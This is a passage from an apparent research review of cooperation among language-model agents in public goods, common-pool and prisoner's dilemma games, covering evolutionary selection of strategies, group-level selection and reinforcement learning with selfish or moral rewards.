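The payoffs may offer a simpler explanation. In this public goods game, the program doubles the pool, so a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The player's net loss is therefore almost twice as large in the larger group. In the common-pool game, a single intensive harvester among restrained ones cuts everyone's next harvest, including its own, by 16% in a group of four but by only 0.8% in a group of 64.

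Other players' reactions probably strengthen the effect. Many strategies cooperate only if enough others did so in the last round. In a group of four, one player's move is one of the three each opponent sees, so it can easily tip the others into cooperating or defecting. In a group of 64, it is one of 63, so it is much less likely to change what they do.

### Selection among pairs

Selection had the opposite effect in a tournament of two-player games. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the design of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) with four newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, then turned them into code. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds.

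Each simulated population had 12 agents, all using strategies from one model. Agents that earned more were more likely to be copied, and the copies replaced other agents until all 12 had the same disposition. Populations began with either four agents of each disposition or eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other dispositions. If payoffs made no difference, the aggressive disposition would take over in 33% of runs from the equal start and 67% of runs from the mostly aggressive start.

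The prompts came in three styles. The default asked for a strategy in the language of game theory, the story version presented the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and the refined version had the model criticise and rewrite its default strategy. The table shows how often the aggressive disposition took over under the default, story and refined prompts, in that order. In games with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

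| Model | Equal start (%) | Equal start, errors (%) | Aggressive start (%) | Aggressive start, errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 5 / 23 | 24 / 28 / 29 | 12 / 32 / 59 | 60 / 64 / 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 24 / 21 | 20 / 40 / 36 | 24 / 65 / 56 | 61 / 77 / 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 19 / 27 | 31 / 36 / 32 | 36 / 60 / 62 | 63 / 70 / 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 12 / 4 | 14 / 31 / 25 | 22 / 46 / 28 | 52 / 66 / 60 |

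Without errors, the aggressive disposition always did worse than chance. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that, from an equal start, the cooperative disposition won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral disposition did in the other two. With the default prompt, though, neutral strategies cooperated at least 88% of the time with cooperative and neutral partners, so the distinction between cooperative and neutral wins means little. The finding that the aggressive disposition rarely won is firmer.

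With Claude's default strategies, two aggressive agents playing each other earned 1 point each per round, while two cooperative agents earned 2.98 each. When an aggressive agent played a cooperative one, both earned about 1.89 because the cooperative strategy retaliated. Even in a population with eight aggressive agents, a cooperative agent would average about 2.2 points per round and an aggressive one 1.3.

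Under the story prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies protected less well against exploitation. When they played aggressive strategies, they earned 0.99 and the aggressive ones earned 1.80. In a population with eight aggressive agents, those agents would average 1.43 and the cooperative ones 1.33. Aggressive strategies took over in 65% of runs.

Errors helped the aggressive disposition in all 12 combinations from an equal start. With a 10% chance of a flipped move for each player, something goes wrong in about one round in five, and strategies that retaliate can punish a partner that meant to cooperate. From the aggressive start with errors, aggression did better than chance in three combinations, all of them Gemini's. (The paper's text counts two, but its table also has Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70% with the story prompt.)

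Asking models to refine their strategies made aggression more successful than under the default prompt for all four models, from both starts, although GPT-5.4 Mini's success rate from an equal start without errors rose only from 2% to 4%. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that prompts meant to improve an agent's strategy may make aggressive populations more likely. But refinement also changed how aggressive strategies behaved. Claude's refined ones earned 2.43 points a round from one another, compared with 1 point for the default ones, so a population they took over would still get most of the benefit of cooperation.

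The prompting style mattered at least as much as the developer, which the paper calls the strongest correlate of the outcome. From the aggressive start without errors, Claude's result ranged from 12% to 59% across prompting styles, while the four models' default results ranged only from 12% to 36%.

The newer models were about as cooperative as those in the 2025 study, where aggression won 4% of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14% for GPT-4o with the default prompt and an equal start. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Willis and colleagues reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put their own gain first. The May version compares only three current models, so it does not test that trend.

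### When selection favours cooperation

Copying high-scoring agents spreads whichever strategies score well in a given game, so the two sets of results are compatible. In a long game between two players, retaliation hurts only the player who defected, and two cooperators score far higher than two defectors. In a group of 64 where players see only a total, retaliation hurts cooperators and defectors alike, and a defector loses almost nothing.

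In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 copies of GPT-4o played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with partners in a network. The simulation copied and altered their prompts over 100 generations. Cooperation lasted in English, French and Hindi, but its stability depended on the shape of the network.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) changed the rules of a dilemma in which agents order cheap or expensive meals. When the set-up gave no explicit values for punishment, defectors took over by the second iteration. In a later set-up, every agent adopted a strategy of ordering cheap meals and punishing agents who didn't.

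Selection can lower cooperation even when a group needs it to avoid a loss. In Huynh and colleagues' six-player risk game, copying high earners made groups less likely to reach their target. Tewolde and colleagues found that enforced contracts raised cooperation most. These contracts should have the opposite effect to copying high earners, because a player who signs one no longer gains by defecting.

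The effect of selection also depends on the model. In a donation game run by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, the higher-earning half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Selection may not explain all of these results, because models that write new strategies from old ones can drift in one direction even without it.

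*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for such drift. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts solved arithmetic problems for pay. The program removed agents that went bankrupt and replaced them with altered copies of profitable ones. In the control version, which removed and copied agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. The rise was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to show why a control is useful.

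In a market that charged agents for every token they wrote, selection also changed a trait that had no price. The agents came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. They did not know the payment rule and got no feedback, so they could not have planned this. The experiment was not a social dilemma, but the same could happen in one. If users copy agents for their speed or low price, and those agents also happen to cooperate less, cooperation will decline without anyone choosing selfishness.

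### Competition between groups

Whether users copy successful individuals or successful groups can reverse the direction of selection. Take two groups of four playing one round of the same public goods game, in which each player contributes 1 unit or keeps it:

| | Cooperators | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
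| **Group B** | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Defectors earn 1 point more than cooperators in both groups, so users who copy the highest earners will copy defectors. But group A earns more than group B. If group B copies group A as a whole, the share of cooperators rises from half to three quarters.

Selection can act on individuals and groups at the same time, which theorists call multilevel selection. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) models groups that grow and divide. In this model, careful use of a resource spreads most readily when groups are small and members rarely move between them. *When groups attract* (2026) compares three copying rules in simulations, and the rule based on groups promotes cooperation most.

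Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether language models fit a related idea about people, that repeated play and rivalry between groups sustain cooperation together, though neither does so reliably alone. Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three conditions. In the first, there were no teams. In the second, the agents were split into two teams of three and played only members of the other team. In the third, the combined condition, they had the same teams but played everyone. The table gives the cooperation rate overall, then in the first round of each match.

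| Model | Repeated play only (%) | Team rivalry only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22 / 27 | 23 / 26 | 32 / 39 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21 / 29 | 13 / 29 | 43 / 43 |
| Cogito 14B | 50 / 61 | 59 / 71 | 55 / 65 |

Qwen and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, as the theory predicts. Cogito did not, and it also did worst on the researchers' questions about the game.

However, the agents' stated goal also changed between conditions. They had to seek the highest personal score in the condition without teams, the highest team score in the rivalry condition, and both in the combined condition. An agent seeking a high team score should always cooperate with a teammate, because the pair earns 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. The combined condition was also the only one with matches between teammates (6 of its 15), and most of the extra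 cooperation came from those matches. Much of the increase may therefore come from agents following their instructions.

The rise in first-round cooperation is more interesting because agents didn't yet know which team their opponent was on. But in the combined condition, two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, compared with none under rivalry alone, so a calculating agent had more reason to open with cooperation. A fairer test would keep the goal and the mix of opponents the same and vary only whether the teams compete. The study shows how models respond to rivalry, but it copied no agents, so it didn't test whether rivalry would make cooperative agents spread.

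### Training on an agent's own payoff

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act many times and making the choices that earned more reward more likely. Suppose two agents learn this way in the single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. If one agent cooperates with probability *p* and its partner with probability *q*, the agent's average payoff is

1 + 2*q* − *p*

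The agent earns more by lowering *p* whatever its partner does, so training on its own payoff pushes *p* down. Suppose both agents start at 0.9 and earn 1.9 each. If one drops to 0.8, it earns 2.0 and its partner earns 1.7. Training also lowers the partner's *p*, and once both are at 0.8 they earn 1.8 each. The process continues until neither cooperates and both earn 1, even if neither agent understands the game.

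A developer can change the reward instead of the game. If each agent's reward is the sum of both payoffs, the reward is 2 + *p* + *q*, so training pushes *p* up. This reward uses the weight *a* = 0 from earlier, but applies it through training instead of a prompt.

Another option is to keep the agent's own payoff but subtract a penalty *c* whenever it defects on a cooperator. Cooperating more often then helps the agent only if *cq* is greater than 1, where *q* is the probability that its partner cooperates. With a penalty of 3, training leads to cooperation if the partner already cooperates more than a third of the time, and to defection otherwise.

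In 2025 Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues trained a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, with moral rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward was the players' combined payoff, and another penalised the model for defecting on a partner who had just cooperated. Moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training, and some of the strategies it learned carried over to other two-player games.

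Transfer of this kind could come from a habit of picking the cooperative action or from concern for the partner. Games in which cooperating helps nobody would distinguish between the two. One example is the risk game with no risk, in which four of five models kept paying.

Rewarding an agent for the combined payoff also leaves it open to exploitation. It keeps cooperating with a partner who always defects, and its principal gets nothing. Users who compare payoffs would soon abandon such an agent, so its developer may lose them to one who doesn't train for cooperation this way.

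Partner-aware learning tries to avoid this problem by taking into account that, in a repeated game, the partner may respond to what the agent does. Ordinary training treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. If the partner raises *q* by *s* units for each unit the agent raises *p*, the agent's payoff changes by 2*s* − 1 per unit of *p*. Cooperating more raises the agent's payoff whenever *s* is above one half, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff has a reason to encourage its partner to cooperate and to stop cooperating with one that does not respond.

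In 2025, Dereck Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made initially cooperative language models opportunistic, to the point of exploiting advanced commercial models. They then trained agents with Advantage Alignment, which makes an action that benefits the partner more likely when the interaction has gone well for the agent. These agents earned higher combined payoffs and resisted exploitation by greedy partners, including in a new game where players have to exchange information in ordinary language to do well.

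The method depends on partners noticing and responding to what the agent does. In an anonymous group of 64, one agent's restraint hardly changes what the others see, so *s* would be close to zero and training would probably lead back to defection.
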